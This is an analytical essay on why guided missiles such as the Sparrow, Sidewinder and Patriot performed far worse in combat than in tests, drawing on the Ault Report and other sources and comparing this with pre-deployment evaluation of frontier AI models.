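# The gap between test-range and combat performance of precision weapons, and what it implies for AI evaluations

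## Guided missiles, weapon tests and kill probability

A guided missile, unlike a bullet or a shell, can change course towards its target after launch. Armed forces test guided missiles before buying them in quantity, and use the results to predict how often they will succeed in war. The test-combat gap is the difference between that predicted rate and the rate in combat, and for some well-known weapons it has been very large. *Adapting to Disruption* (Angevine, 2020) reports that operational tests before the Vietnam War led to a predicted hit rate of 71 percent for the American Sparrow air-to-air missile, but fewer than 9 percent of the Sparrows fired over North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968 scored kills. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) recounts how, after the 1991 war, the US Army lowered its success rate for the ground-based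 Patriot missile against Iraqi ballistic missiles from 96 percent to 69 and then to 59, and how outside analysts contested even the last figure.

AI developers face a similar prediction problem. Before they release a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), they run a pre-deployment evaluation, which tests the model's abilities and conduct. The testers, who may work for the developer or an outside body, give the model tasks such as writing software, answering questions about dangerous chemistry or breaking into a simulated computer network. They also try to get it to comply with harmful requests and check whether it keeps to its instructions. Depending on the results, the developer may release the model, restrict what it can do or who can use it, or hold it back. If it is released, millions of people may use it for tasks that no tester tried, and the developer cannot know from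 the test results alone how well they will carry over. Weapon testers have a much longer record of making such predictions and seeing how they turned out.

### How the three missiles find their targets

The AIM-7 Sparrow homes on the launching fighter's radar signal as it reflects off the target. Because the missile has no transmitter of its own, an arrangement called semi-active guidance, the crew has to keep the fighter's radar on the target while the missile flies. Watts (2007), in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks*, traces the choice of radar to the missile's intended job. In the 1950s the US Navy expected Soviet bombers to attack its aircraft carriers, possibly at night or in bad weather, and wanted to shoot them down from a long way off. It put the Sparrow on the F-4 Phantom, a two-seat interceptor with a powerful radar. In a head-on approach, an F-4 crew could launch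 an early Sparrow from more than 20 nautical miles, well before they could see the other aircraft. They could also fire from the side or from behind.

Those ranges apply only to a suitable target. A missile's launch envelope is the set of ranges, altitudes, angles and target manoeuvres within which a crew can expect it to hit. Outside the envelope, even a missile in perfect working order will probably miss. The envelope changes with the target's behaviour, but the F-4's missile-control computer assumed a high-altitude bomber that did not manoeuvre, according to Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969). The report is usually called the Ault Report, after Captain Frank Ault, who led the Navy inquiry that produced it.

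The AIM-9 Sidewinder needs no radar because its seeker detects infrared radiation and steers the missile towards the source of heat, which on a jet fighter is the engine. Young (2021), in *Freedom's "Flying Snake"*, describes how the physicist William McLean and his team at the Navy's China Lake test station in California kept the design small and cheap, while the Navy's ordnance officials wanted large radar-guided missiles for killing bombers. McLean insisted that the Sidewinder be no larger than an existing five-inch rocket, so that most naval fighters could carry it. He gave it a small warhead with a proximity fuze, which detonates the warhead when the missile passes close to the target, so it doesn't need a direct hit.

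This simplicity limited the missile to a narrow envelope. A pilot with an early Sidewinder had to get into a cone of sky behind the enemy aircraft, in daylight and clear air, because the seeker could not pick out the engine from other angles or through cloud. At 30,000 feet, against a target flying straight at the same speed, the missile had a range of 15,000 to 20,000 feet, and perhaps half that at low altitude. Watts notes that the envelope almost disappeared if the target turned at five times the force of gravity.

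The Patriot is launched from the ground, and most of its computing is done there. A battery has a radar, a control station and eight launchers with four missiles each. The radar tracks the incoming target and the outgoing interceptor at the same time. The interceptor also receives the radar's echo from the target and relays it to the ground, where a computer calculates a correction and sends it back. Engineers call this track-via-missile guidance. As Sullivan and colleagues explain, the interceptor is meant to fly back along the target's path and meet it nearly head-on. In the last moments, a small radar inside the interceptor triggers the warhead, which throws out about 900 pellets of 50 grams each.

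The Army designed the Patriot for Europe, to defend against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, according to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Two upgrades in the late 1980s adapted it to also defend against short-range ballistic missiles, which burn their fuel early and then fall towards the target at great speed. The first, PAC-1, changed the software so that the radar could track these missiles. The second, PAC-2, added a new fuze and heavier pellets to give the warhead a better chance of destroying them. Before the 1991 Gulf War, nobody had used the Patriot against Scuds, the Soviet-designed missiles that Iraq had modified for longer range.

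### Kill probability and its denominators

Kill probability is the chance that one firing destroys its target. Analysts write it P<sub>K</sub>. Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, teaching notes from the US Naval Postgraduate School, builds it up from the miss distance. For each distance *r* there is some probability *D*(*r*) that a weapon which misses by that much will still kill. The kill probability is the average of *D*(*r*) over all the misses the weapon is likely to make. In the simplest case the warhead kills everything within a lethal radius *R* and nothing beyond it, and the shots scatter evenly around the target. Then

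P<sub>K</sub> = 1 − 0.5<sup>(R/CEP)²</sup>

where CEP, the circular error probable, is the radius of the circle that contains half the shots. A weapon whose lethal radius equals its CEP kills half the time. If engineers halve the CEP, the exponent rises from 1 to 4 and the kill probability goes to 94 percent. They could get the same result by doubling the lethal radius, but for a weapon that kills by blast this takes about eight times the explosive energy. Hence the appeal of guidance.

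The formula assumes that the missile has worked all the way to the target. For that to happen, the aircraft's radar and computer have to function, the crew has to fire inside the envelope, the motor has to light and the guidance has to hold. The fuze then has to go off at the right moment. The chances multiply, so if each of these five steps succeeds 90 percent of the time, all five succeed together only 59 percent of the time.

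Crews often fire more than one missile at a target to improve the odds. If each has a kill probability of 50 percent, the chance that both fail is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent, so the pair should kill the target 75 percent of the time. This holds only if the missiles fail independently. A misaligned radar or a wrong estimate of the target's position sends both to the same wrong place, and the second missile then adds much less than 25 percentage points to the kill probability. Washburn calls this shared part of the error the bias, and when it is present there is no simple exact formula for the combined kill probability.

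A published kill rate also depends on what the analyst divides by. Suppose a battery tries to fire two interceptors at each of five incoming missiles. Two interceptors fail to launch, and the other eight destroy four of the missiles. If all the interceptors assigned to one missile count as one engagement, the kill rate is 80% per engagement, 50% per interceptor launched and 40% per attempted launch.

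| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per firing attempt | 4 kills in 10 attempts | 40% |
| Per missile launched | 4 kills from 8 missiles | 50% |
| Per engagement | 4 kills in 5 engagements | 80% |

All three figures are right. The people the battery defends care about the 80 percent, and the officer who has to order enough interceptors for the next attack cares about the 40 percent. If one interceptor burst in the debris of a target that another had already destroyed, the battery scored five hits but only four kills. That gives a fourth figure, a hit rate of 62.5 percent per missile launched.

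The choice made a real difference in the Gulf War. Patriot crews typically launched two missiles at each target, and they launched 159 in all, according to Davis (1992), in *Operation Desert Storm*, testimony to Congress on behalf of GAO. The Army scored the Patriot by engagement, and its deputy project manager told GAO that the number of missiles launched had no bearing on effectiveness. Davis disagreed: whether it took one Patriot or a dozen to stop a Scud mattered. The numbers bear him out. Sullivan and colleagues put the engagements at about 44, so a perfect score of 44 out of 44 would still have meant only about 28 kills per hundred missiles. (Crews fired some of the 159 at false targets, which is a failing of a different kind but uses up missiles all the same.)

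The Sparrow's kill rate in the same war depends heavily on the denominator. American and allied fighters scored 26 kills with a much-improved model. Logistics records list 88 of these missiles as expended, which gives a kill rate of 29.5 percent. Watts prefers 61.9 percent, which counts only the 42 Sparrows fired in encounters that ended with the loss of an Iraqi aircraft. He has a fair reason, since the logistics total may include missiles that ground crews damaged or that pilots fired after the fighting stopped, and a separate count of Sparrows expended on combat sorties came to 43. But his denominator excludes every encounter in which all the missiles missed, which would inflate any weapon's kill rate.

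### Developmental and operational tests

Engineers run a developmental test to find out whether a weapon meets its specification. They choose the target, the range and the weather, and they fit instruments to record what each part of the missile does. In the 1960s manufacturers ran acceptance tests at the factory, and the Navy's missile centre at Point Mugu, California, test-fired production missiles.

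In an operational test, ordinary crews use the weapon under conditions meant to resemble war. The Navy gave this work to a separate command, the Operational Test and Evaluation Force, so that the weapon's developers would not be the ones judging it. The Air Force also ran firing programmes, including Sparrow Shoot in the United States and Combat Sage in the western Pacific, both listed in the Naval Air Systems Command review. As expected, the Sparrow's kill rate was lower in operational tests than in developmental tests, which had produced rates of 80 to 90 percent.

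Both kinds of test produce a rate from a limited number of shots, because each shot uses up an expensive missile. If a missile hits 14 times in 20 firings, its measured hit rate is 70 percent, but the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 88 percent, so a missile with a true rate near either end could have produced the same score. Testers also have to decide which firings count. They may declare a firing a "no-test" and drop it from the total when something other than the missile spoiled it, such as a fault in the target drone. This is reasonable when the missile wasn't at fault, but each failure they drop raises the measured hit rate. Firing more shots narrows the interval but doesn't improve representativeness, which is the degree to which the test conditions match the conditions of use in the respects that affect the outcome.

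Large decisions, especially about production, depend on these rates. China Lake first fired a Sidewinder successfully in September 1953, the Navy approved production in March 1955, and after further trials at sea the missile went to the carriers in July 1956. Manufacturers built perhaps 40,000 Sparrow III missiles between 1956 and 1980, including about 25,000 of the models that F-4 crews used in Southeast Asia.

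Kill probability also shapes tactics. According to Watts, pilots who flew Air Force interceptors in the late 1960s and early 1970s recalled that their doctrine was to open an attack on Soviet bombers with the Genie, an unguided nuclear rocket, and keep their guided Falcon missiles in reserve. This was because the Genie had a higher kill probability, even though firing it had a good chance of blinding the crew, at least momentarily, and disrupting their radar.

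The best-known decision of this kind was to put the F-4 into service without a gun. The Navy left the gun out of the design because it was so confident in the pairing of the fighter's radar with the Sparrow missile, which was at first the F-4's only air-to-air weapon. By 1960 the Sidewinder had a kill rate of around 60 percent, and Young recounts that many officers thought the two missiles together made guns unnecessary. That figure deserved more suspicion than it got, because it mixed test firings with combat. The combat was mostly one fight over the Taiwan Strait in September 1958, when Nationalist Chinese pilots shot down at least four MiG-17s whose pilots had no idea what the new missile could do.

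Planners left out the gun partly because of the missiles' test scores and partly because many of them already believed that jets were too fast for dogfights. As early as 1949, Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research in the Second World War, had predicted that the speed of jets would make dogfights "almost impossible". The Navy and the Air Force bought more than 2,500 F-4s without an internal gun. Angevine writes that by the spring of 1967 several Air Force reports had named the missing gun as one reason for the low kill rate against North Vietnamese fighters. The first gun pods, carried under the aircraft, reached Southeast Asia that April, and the F-4E, with a built-in gun, followed in November 1968.

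## Where the Sparrow's kill probability was lost between factory and combat

The Sparrow's success rate fell from 80–90 percent in developmental tests to a predicted 71 percent after operational tests, and then to about 8 percent in combat. Three sources give nearly the same combat count. Watts, using the Red Baron studies, in which military analysts reconstructed the air fights over Vietnam, counts 26 kills in 331 firing attempts between June 1965 and October 1968. Angevine gives about 27 kills from about 330 missiles. A press article, *Why America's Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield*, gives 27 from 340, using data from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments in Washington.

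Planners had expected slightly less of the Sidewinder than of the Sparrow, but it did better in combat. Angevine gives its predicted hit rate as 65 percent, and *The Gun Resurrected*, a chapter of Steven Fino's *All the Missiles Work* (2010), gives 68 percent. In combat, about 15 percent of shots with the early model, the AIM-9B, scored kills. The press article reports 29 successes in 187 launches of the early versions, or about 16 percent.

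These comparisons mix hits with kills. The prediction of 71 percent was for hits, and a missile can hit an aircraft without bringing it down. Watts lists 612 Sparrow firing attempts over the whole war, from 1965 to 1973, with 97 hits and 56 kills. That is a kill rate of 9 percent and a hit rate of about 16 percent, which is still far below the predicted 71 percent.

*The Gun Resurrected* recounts a fight on 23 April 1966 in which four F-4Cs met four MiG-17s and launched five Sparrows, four of which failed in three different ways. One crew fired inside the missile's minimum range, two missiles' motors never lit, and a fourth missile guided towards its target but missed. The fifth shot down a MiG. Between 23 April and 11 May, Air Force crews fired 13 Sparrows in all and tried to fire three more that never left the aircraft, but they got no second kill.

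### The Ault Report's chain of stages

In the Ault Report, dated 1 January 1969, Naval Air Systems Command divided a Sparrow firing into a sequence of stages and estimated how often each stage succeeded in three sets of firings. In the first set, the Navy's missile centre at Point Mugu fired newly made missiles to check production quality. The second consisted of fleet firings in the United States. The third combined the Red Baron records with the Navy's latest combat firings.

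| Stage | New missiles | Fleet firings in the US | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's missile control system | 0.87 | 0.57 | not separable |
| Missile | 0.82 | 0.65 | not separable |
| Control system and missile together | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Motor firing | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Aircrew | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Fuzing | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| **Total** | **0.57** | **0.23** | **0.13** |

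The missile control system is the equipment on the fighter, mainly the radar and a computer, that tracks the target and prepares the missile for launch. The third row is the product of the two rows above it, apart from a small rounding difference in the first column. The total is the product of the third row and the three rows below it, which for combat is 0.34 × 0.75 × 0.68 × 0.74 = 0.13.

The combat column has no separate figures for the control system and the missile because Ault's team could not tell their failures apart. With either failure, the missile flew off and missed. On a test range, telemetry (a radio transmitter in the missile that reports what each part is doing) can show which one failed, but the Navy had no telemetry programme for combat firings.

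The combat total of 0.13 is higher than the 8 percent kill rate, probably because the chain stops at the fuze. A warhead can detonate at the right moment without bringing down the target. In Watts's figures for the whole war, 58 percent of hits were kills. Applying that share to 0.13 gives about 7.5 percent, close to the rate that he and Angevine report.

Factory-fresh missiles, shown in the first column, scored only 57 percent against a predicted 71 percent, so part of the shortfall came before the losses shown in the table.

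### Dividing up the loss

Subtraction can't assign each stage a fixed share of the fall from 0.57 to 0.13, because the stages' probabilities multiply and each share depends on the order in which the stages are counted. The motor, for example, fired 98 percent of the time in new missiles and 75 percent of the time in combat. If that were the only thing to go wrong with a new missile, its kill probability would fall from 0.57 to 0.44, a loss of 13 percentage points. If mechanics had repaired only the motor in combat missiles, their kill probability would have risen from 0.13 to 0.17, a gain of 4 points.

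Logarithms remove the difficulty, since they turn a product into a sum. Each stage's share of the loss is then the same in whatever order one takes them:

ln(0.57/0.13) ≈ ln(0.72/0.34) + ln(0.98/0.75) + ln(0.99/0.68) + ln(0.81/0.74)

1.48 ≈ 0.750 + 0.268 + 0.376 + 0.090

The control system and missile together account for 0.750 of 1.48, or about half. The same calculation works for each leg of the journey, from new missiles to fleet firings at home and from there to combat. As percentages of the whole loss, the shares are:

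| Stage | New missiles to fleet firings | Fleet firings to combat | Whole loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control system and missile | 45 | 6 | 51 |
| Motor firing | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Aircrew | 2 | 23 | 25 |
| Fuzing | 7 | −1 | 6 |
| **All stages** | **62** | **38** | **100** |

About 62 percent of the loss arose between the tests of new missiles and the fleet firings in the United States, which involved no enemy fire. The control system and the missile accounted for nearly three-quarters of that portion. In combat, with the same kind of equipment, the combined success rate of those two stages fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The further loss in combat came mainly from a lower success rate for the aircrew and, to a lesser degree, the motor.

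More realistic tests at home could have revealed most of the Sparrow's problems before the war. Fleet crews could have fired missiles that had spent time on a carrier, using fighters maintained by ordinary squadrons. The tests would have used up missiles and target drones, but they would have given planners a figure nearer 23 percent than 71.

Crew error can explain only part of the failure. Even if every crew had performed perfectly in combat and every motor had lit, the overall kill probability would have been only 0.34 × 0.74, or 25 percent.

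### Why the fleet's missiles did worse than new ones

Ault's team found many problems rather than one large defect. At a symposium at Point Mugu in August 1968, more than 200 people from industry, the fleet and the shore bases identified slightly over 200 problems, and Naval Air Systems Command described the way to improvement as "a virtual jungle". Between August and November, while the team was working, Navy crews fired another 12 Sparrows in combat, none of which shot down an aircraft.

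Maintaining the control system was a large part of the problem. Analysts had repeatedly identified this equipment as the key to a successful Sparrow firing, yet until July 1968 the Navy had no overhaul programme for the version in the F-4B. The newer version, in the F-4J, ran for only five to ten hours between failures. It had built-in tests to help mechanics find faults, but in a study at Miramar, the home base of the Pacific Fleet's fighter squadrons, these tests prompted only 20 percent of maintenance work and traced the fault to a removable part only 18 percent of the time. On the first carrier to take the system to Southeast Asia, mechanics often used trial and error instead. Spare parts were also scarce.

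The missiles also deteriorated. A fighter could carry the same Sparrow on dozens of flights without firing it, and on a carrier every flight meant a catapult launch and an arrested landing. Watts describes the Sparrow's electronics as hand-soldered and full of vacuum tubes, and they withstood this treatment poorly. The rules required the ship's crew to test each missile after 10 and 20 flights and to send it ashore for a check after 50. But as Ault's team pointed out, testing only weeds out missiles that have already failed and doesn't make the others more reliable. The test sets on the ships also didn't always give the same results as the ones at the depots.

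A Sparrow guidance section that failed a test took 270 to 296 days to come back from repair in the United States. About 31 percent of guidance sections were in that repair pipeline at any time. The sailors who assembled and loaded the missiles also worked on other ordnance, and few had much training in missiles. Naval Air Systems Command noted that missiles often performed poorly when they were handled like bombs.

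The Sidewinder suffered less from these problems because fewer things could go wrong with it. Before a flight, the ground crew could check its seeker by shining a flashlight at it and listening for a tone. The Navy's review found that the Sidewinder outperformed the Sparrow in firings at home as well as in combat, and attributed this to the Sidewinder's simplicity and its independence from the control system.

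Ault's team blamed most of the motor failures on the way the Sparrow had been adapted to the F-4. Engineers had designed the missile to leave the aircraft along a rail, but the F-4 carried it half-recessed in the underside of the fuselage, and a launcher had to push it clear before the motor lit. Unlike guidance failures, misfires kept rising at each stage, from 2 percent in new missiles to 13 percent in the fleet firings and 25 percent in combat.

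The Red Baron analysts independently found that crews took over a third of the 331 Sparrow shots of 1965 to 1968 outside the missile's launch envelope, which roughly agrees with the 32 percent aircrew failure rate in the Ault Report's table. If none of those shots could have succeeded, the remaining 220 or so produced all 26 kills, a success rate of 12 percent, so even crews that fired inside the envelope could expect seven or eight failures for every kill.

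The Sidewinder figures also show that poor shooting can't explain why the Sparrow was less successful. Crews fired almost half of their 286 Sidewinder shots outside the envelope, a larger share than with the Sparrow, but the Sidewinder still had a higher kill rate.

### Faults that hide other faults

Multiplying the stages' success rates assumes that the stages fail independently and that improving one would not change the success rates of the others. Neither assumption is certain to hold. When a missile's motor does not light, no one can tell whether its guidance or fuze would have worked, so early faults can hide later ones.

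The US Navy had learned this in the Second World War through the combat failures of the Mark 14, the standard torpedo of its submarines in the Pacific. The Mark 14 had three separate faults. It ran too deep. Its magnetic exploder, meant to set off the warhead beneath the target's keel, often fired too early or not at all. Its contact exploder, the backup, tended to jam. When submarine captains complained of misses and duds, the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the torpedo, at first blamed bad aim and poor maintenance.

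In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had his crews fire torpedoes through a fishing net off Western Australia and measure the height of the holes. The torpedoes were running about 11 feet deeper than their settings. Crews corrected for this, but ships still failed to sink. The magnetic exploder then came under suspicion because too many warheads were going off before they reached the target. In June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines to disconnect the exploder.

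The torpedoes then depended on the contact exploder, and its fault became plain within weeks. In July the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at a Japanese tanker, and most of them hit without exploding. Drop tests in Hawaii showed that the firing pin was likely to jam when the torpedo hit squarely and worked more often on a glancing blow, so the captains who aimed best had been getting the most duds. Crews did not have a reliable contact exploder until the autumn of 1943, nearly two years into the war.

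At each step the Navy found and corrected a real fault, but the torpedo still did not work. Anyone estimating the contact exploder's reliability in early 1942 would have had few clean hits to work from, because so many torpedoes passed under their targets.

The last row of the Sparrow table has the same weakness. If the combat column is based on about 330 firing attempts, only about 57 missiles reached the fuzing stage. With so few missiles, the 95 percent confidence interval around the combat fuzing rate of 0.74 runs from roughly 0.61 to 0.83. That range includes the 0.81 rate for new missiles, so the 6 percent of the loss attributed to fuzing could be due to chance.

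A badly handled Sparrow may also have had several faults with one cause, unlike the Mark 14, whose faults were independent and happened to occur in sequence. If rough handling on a carrier damaged both a missile's motor connection and its guidance, a better motor would save missiles that were more likely than average to fail at guidance. The gain in kills would then be smaller than the table implies.

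The table's columns also describe different missiles, because nobody followed one batch of Sparrows from the factory to Vietnam. Naval Air Systems Command complained that the tests of new missiles concentrated on the missile and left out much of the rest of the system. This would make the figures in the first column too high and overstate the share of the loss that arose at home. The 62 percent figure is therefore approximate, but only a large error would change the conclusion that the fleet firings had already exposed a serious problem.

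The split between crew and equipment is less certain. An Air Force team that went to Southeast Asia in 1966 thought the Sparrow would have a low kill probability even with proper maintenance. According to *The Gun Resurrected*, the team found that four of the missiles from 23 and 24 April had missed after launches under ideal conditions, and it could not explain why. Two years later, Ault's team thought poor reliability and maintenance had done more harm than design faults. The table supports Ault on the losses that arose at home, since new missiles of the same basic design did much better, but supports him less well on those that arose in combat, where the aircrew account for the largest single loss.

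The Ault Report counts a shot fired outside the envelope as a crew error. But the F-4's computer calculated the envelope for a bomber, so crews had to judge the envelope around a turning fighter themselves, by what Ault's team called "eyeball and intuition". They also had to judge it in advance, because the radar and missile needed about 3.8 seconds to get ready and another 1.4 seconds passed between the trigger and the launch. A turning MiG could leave the envelope in that time. When experienced pilots from a Navy test squadron flew mock fights over an instrumented range at Point Mugu, about half of their simulated shots were also out of envelope. If pilots of that quality could not do better, much of the loss that the table assigns to aircrew, a quarter of the total, should be attributed to the weapon.

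## Representative testing: how the firing range differed from air combat over Vietnam

A missile test can give consistent results and still be misleading. Suppose testers fire at a drone that flies straight and level, and hit it 80 percent of the time in January, 79 percent in February and 81 percent in March. Statisticians would call this test reliable because repeating it gives similar results. (Engineers use the word for equipment that rarely breaks down.) If the testers fire hundreds of missiles, chance also has little effect on the result. But an enemy pilot who sees a missile coming will turn hard, and no number of shots at a steady drone can show how often the missile hits a turning aircraft. How well a test predicts performance in combat depends on its representativeness, or how closely its conditions match those of combat.

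Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, note that people use "representative" for a typical case, for a sample whose make-up matches the population's, and more loosely for accuracy or breadth of coverage. Statisticians have argued since the late 19th century about how to choose a representative sample. In the 1950s the psychologist Egon Brunswik complained that experimenters chose their subjects carefully but not the situations they put them in. Weapon testers can make the same mistake by picking missiles at random from the production line but firing them all at the same kind of target.

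### How the mix of conditions changes the kill rate

A missile's overall kill probability is an average over the conditions in which crews fire it:

P<sub>K</sub> = Σ w<sub>c</sub> p<sub>c</sub>

Here p<sub>c</sub> is the kill probability per missile fired in condition c, and w<sub>c</sub> is the share of firings that take place in that condition, with the shares adding up to 1. For example, a hypothetical missile might kill 80 percent of steady targets and 10 percent of turning ones. If 90 percent of firings are at steady targets, its overall kill probability is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. If only 10 percent are, the same missile's overall kill probability is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17.

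Testers don't have to copy the mix of conditions they expect in war. They could fire half their missiles at steady drones and half at turning ones, measure the kill probability for each, and weight the two by how often they expect to meet each kind of target in combat. If the actual mix turns out to be different, they can change the weights and recalculate without firing another missile.

This works only for conditions they have tried. If they fired only at steady drones, and 90 percent of combat targets turn, the steady targets will add 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 to the overall kill probability, but the turning targets could add anything from 0 to 0.9. The total could therefore be anywhere from 8 to 98 percent, and another thousand shots at steady drones would barely narrow that range.

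The margin of error that testers usually report doesn't include this uncertainty. Naval Air Systems Command's Ault Report recommended that the Navy regularly test at least 20 missiles of each type from each repair depot every quarter. If all 20 hit, the 95 percent lower bound on the hit rate is 0.86, because 20 missiles with a true hit rate of 0.86 would all hit only 5 percent of the time. But the bound applies only to the kinds of target, altitude and missile tested.

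Testing every combination of conditions would cost too much. Two altitudes, two kinds of target behaviour, three angles of approach and two states of missile (new, or carried on many flights) make 24 combinations. At 20 shots each, testers would need 480 missiles, more than the 331 Sparrows that crews tried to fire in combat between 1965 and 1968. Testers therefore have to choose which combinations to try, based on which differences they think will matter.

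### Drones and MiGs

According to Angevine, testers before the war fired almost all their missiles at drones that flew high and did not manoeuvre. Many of the drones had artificially strengthened radar returns. The testers stored, maintained and handled the missiles carefully. When one failed, they blamed poor maintenance or a badly run test rather than the design. Over North Vietnam, the targets were small fighters that often flew low and turned hard.

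Altitude matters because a radar looking for a low target also picks up echoes from the ground. The Navy knew this well before the war. In *Summary of Navy Study Program for F4H-1 and F8U-3 Weapon Systems*, Loughmiller, Ryon and colleagues (1958) calculated how the future F-4 and a rival fighter would perform with the Sparrow against a target the size of a B-47, a large American jet bomber. They estimated that the radar would detect the target head-on at 12 to 13 nautical miles at high altitude, but at only about 6 at 1,000 feet. At that height, they calculated, a crew would have almost no chance of a successful head-on attack against a target as fast as the fighter, even assuming that the target flew straight and controllers had directed the fighter perfectly.

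The analysts assumed that a manoeuvring target would be a bomber. They reasoned that a bomber's main job is to deliver its weapon, so they considered only manoeuvres that would not seriously interfere with that. In their model, the bomber weaved with a sideways acceleration of one g. The table gives the percentage chance that a fighter at 30,000 feet would reach a position from which it could launch. In each pair, the first number is for a steady bomber and the second is for one that weaves in the most awkward way they modelled.

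| Bomber's speed compared with the fighter's | Approach from head-on | Approach from 30° off the nose |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 45 → 33 | 53 → 51 |
| 80 percent | 52 → 46 | 75 → 62 |
| 45 percent | 79 → 73 | 90 → 85 |

Weaving reduces the chance in every case, but by at most 13 percentage points. A planner could reasonably conclude from these figures that target manoeuvres were a secondary problem.

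A MiG pilot did not have to hold a bombing run, so he could turn as hard as his aircraft allowed. The weaving bomber, flying at about 500 knots, changes direction by roughly 2 degrees a second, compared with about 12 for a fighter in a level five-g turn at 450 knots. In the 5.2 seconds it took to prepare and launch a Sparrow, the bomber would turn about 11 degrees and the fighter about 60. A crew that began its attack from directly behind the MiG could be looking at its side by the time the missile launched.

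The strengthened radar returns made the target easier to detect and track. A radar's energy spreads out on the way to the target and again on the way back, so detection range grows with the fourth root of the echo's strength. A drone that returns 16 times as much energy as a MiG is therefore detectable at twice the distance. The testers may have had good reason to strengthen the echo, since a drone is much smaller than a bomber and a stronger echo makes it a better substitute for one, but this also makes the drone less representative of a MiG.

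### Handling, maintenance and excused failures

Most test missiles did not go through the repeated catapult launches and carrier landings that combat missiles did. Naval Air Systems Command concluded that the Navy's tests of new production missiles were "not doing the job required", partly because they lacked standard procedures and partly because they did not adequately simulate the "real world" of combat. It also wanted detailed plans for testing how missiles from the factory and the repair depots stood up to the vibration, temperatures and altitudes of normal service.

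Some problems appeared only when several fighters flew together, so a test with one fighter and one drone could not have revealed them. Aircraft in the same formation whose radars transmitted on nearly the same frequency could interfere with each other's Sparrow missiles, misleading the guidance or setting off the fuze too early. The Air Force drew attention to this in its 1967 final report on the Sparrow Shoot firings.

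On a range, an F-4 crew could also watch the radar and missile displays inside the cockpit throughout the attack. In a dogfight, pilots had to keep looking outside or lose sight of the enemy. The Ault Report describes this as fighting in a "heads-up" environment with "heads-down" displays.

Excusing failures also raises the measured hit rate. Suppose 12 of 20 missiles hit, and the testers excuse three of the eight misses because of bad maintenance. The hit rate rises from 60 percent to 71 percent (12 of 17). An excuse is legitimate only if the cause of the miss could not occur in combat. A faulty target drone meets that test, but bad maintenance does not. Mechanics make mistakes in wartime too, probably more of them, so a forecast that excludes badly maintained missiles applies only to a fleet without any.

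Angevine may overstate this practice when he writes that testers dismissed "any" failure. For this passage he relies on a history of the air war by Marshall Michel and an essay by Pierre Sprey, a defence analyst who spent much of his career arguing against complex weapons. If the testers had excused every failure, the operational tests would have predicted a hit rate of 100 percent, not 71, so they clearly counted some misses. No one knows how many failures they excused, so no one can correct the 71 percent to include them.

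The mix of conditions in combat also depended on the enemy. Angevine writes that from 1967, MiG-17 pilots circled at low altitude along the routes of American bombing raids and tried to draw the F-4s into slow, turning fights. MiG-21 pilots approached low to avoid radar, climbed behind the American formation and made a single fast pass. In the formula, these tactics increased the shares of the conditions in which American missiles did worst. A test programme could have measured the kill probability in each condition, but an average based on the mix in past fights will be too optimistic once an opponent learns which conditions favour him and makes them more common.

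### The rule that crews must see the target

Over North Vietnam, crews usually had to see an aircraft and identify it as hostile before they fired, because the sky was full of American aircraft and crews had no dependable electronic way to tell them from MiGs. They therefore lost the advantage of the Sparrow's long range. An attack that could have begun at 10 or 20 miles instead began at a few miles, often after the MiG pilot had also seen the F-4.

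The rule therefore reduced the kill rate without any fault in the missile or error by the crew. It is hard to say by how much. Naval Air Systems Command listed rules of engagement as a subject to examine, but it drew no conclusion about them in the main volume of its report, and its table of stages has no row for them. Part of their effect is probably included in the figure for aircrew, since a crew that has to get close enough to see the target is more likely to end up too near it or in a turning fight.

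At low altitude, crews would have had few long-range shots even without the rule. In Navy tests, an early version of the F-4's radar had a detection range of 7.2 nautical miles against a small jet fighter, head-on and at low altitude. Loughmiller and colleagues assumed that wear in service would cut a radar's performance by a factor of ten, which reduces this range to about 4 miles. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 450 knots cover that distance in 16 seconds. The analysts allowed 10 seconds to go from detecting the target to locking the radar onto it, and the Sparrow then needed another 5.2 seconds. That leaves less than a second for the missile to fly. The Navy hoped that improvements would extend the radar's range by about half, which would add some eight seconds, but the crew would still have to do everything right the first time.

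The rule probably did the most harm at higher altitudes, where the radar reached much farther than the crew could see. Without the rule, though, crews would have shot down some American aircraft from long range.

### MacKenzie and Pinch on similarity

Planners who used the test results to predict combat performance had to assume that a shot at a drone was enough like a shot at a MiG. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Trevor Pinch argued that every use of a test depends on this kind of judgement. MacKenzie developed the argument in his work on the accuracy of nuclear missiles, and Pinch applied it to technology in general in a 1993 essay on testing.

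They point out that engineers fire a particular missile at a particular target, but planners want to know what other missiles will do in other circumstances. Any two situations are alike in some ways and different in others, so someone has to decide which differences matter. The test can't show which ones do, because it includes only one of the two situations. Applying the test result to combat also requires many smaller assumptions, such as that the next batch of missiles will resemble the tested batch, that a missile will work as well after fifty flights as after none, and that a squadron crew in danger will perform like a test crew in no danger.

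MacKenzie's main example is the intercontinental missile. The US Air Force fired its test missiles from California towards Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific. In a war with the Soviet Union, the missiles would have flown over the Arctic, where small variations in gravity would have pushed them off course differently than over the Pacific. Critics argued that accuracy measured over the Pacific might not hold on the Arctic route. The missiles' defenders replied that they understood gravity well enough to correct for the change. Neither side could prove its case with a test flight over the North Pole to the Soviet Union.

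People on both sides of such disputes often had something to gain. Barry Goldwater, the 1964 Republican presidential candidate, made the supposed accuracy of missiles a campaign issue (*Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"*, a reading group's 2007 notes on MacKenzie). He pointed out that nobody had tested the missiles rigorously. He also strongly supported manned bombers, their main rival for funding.

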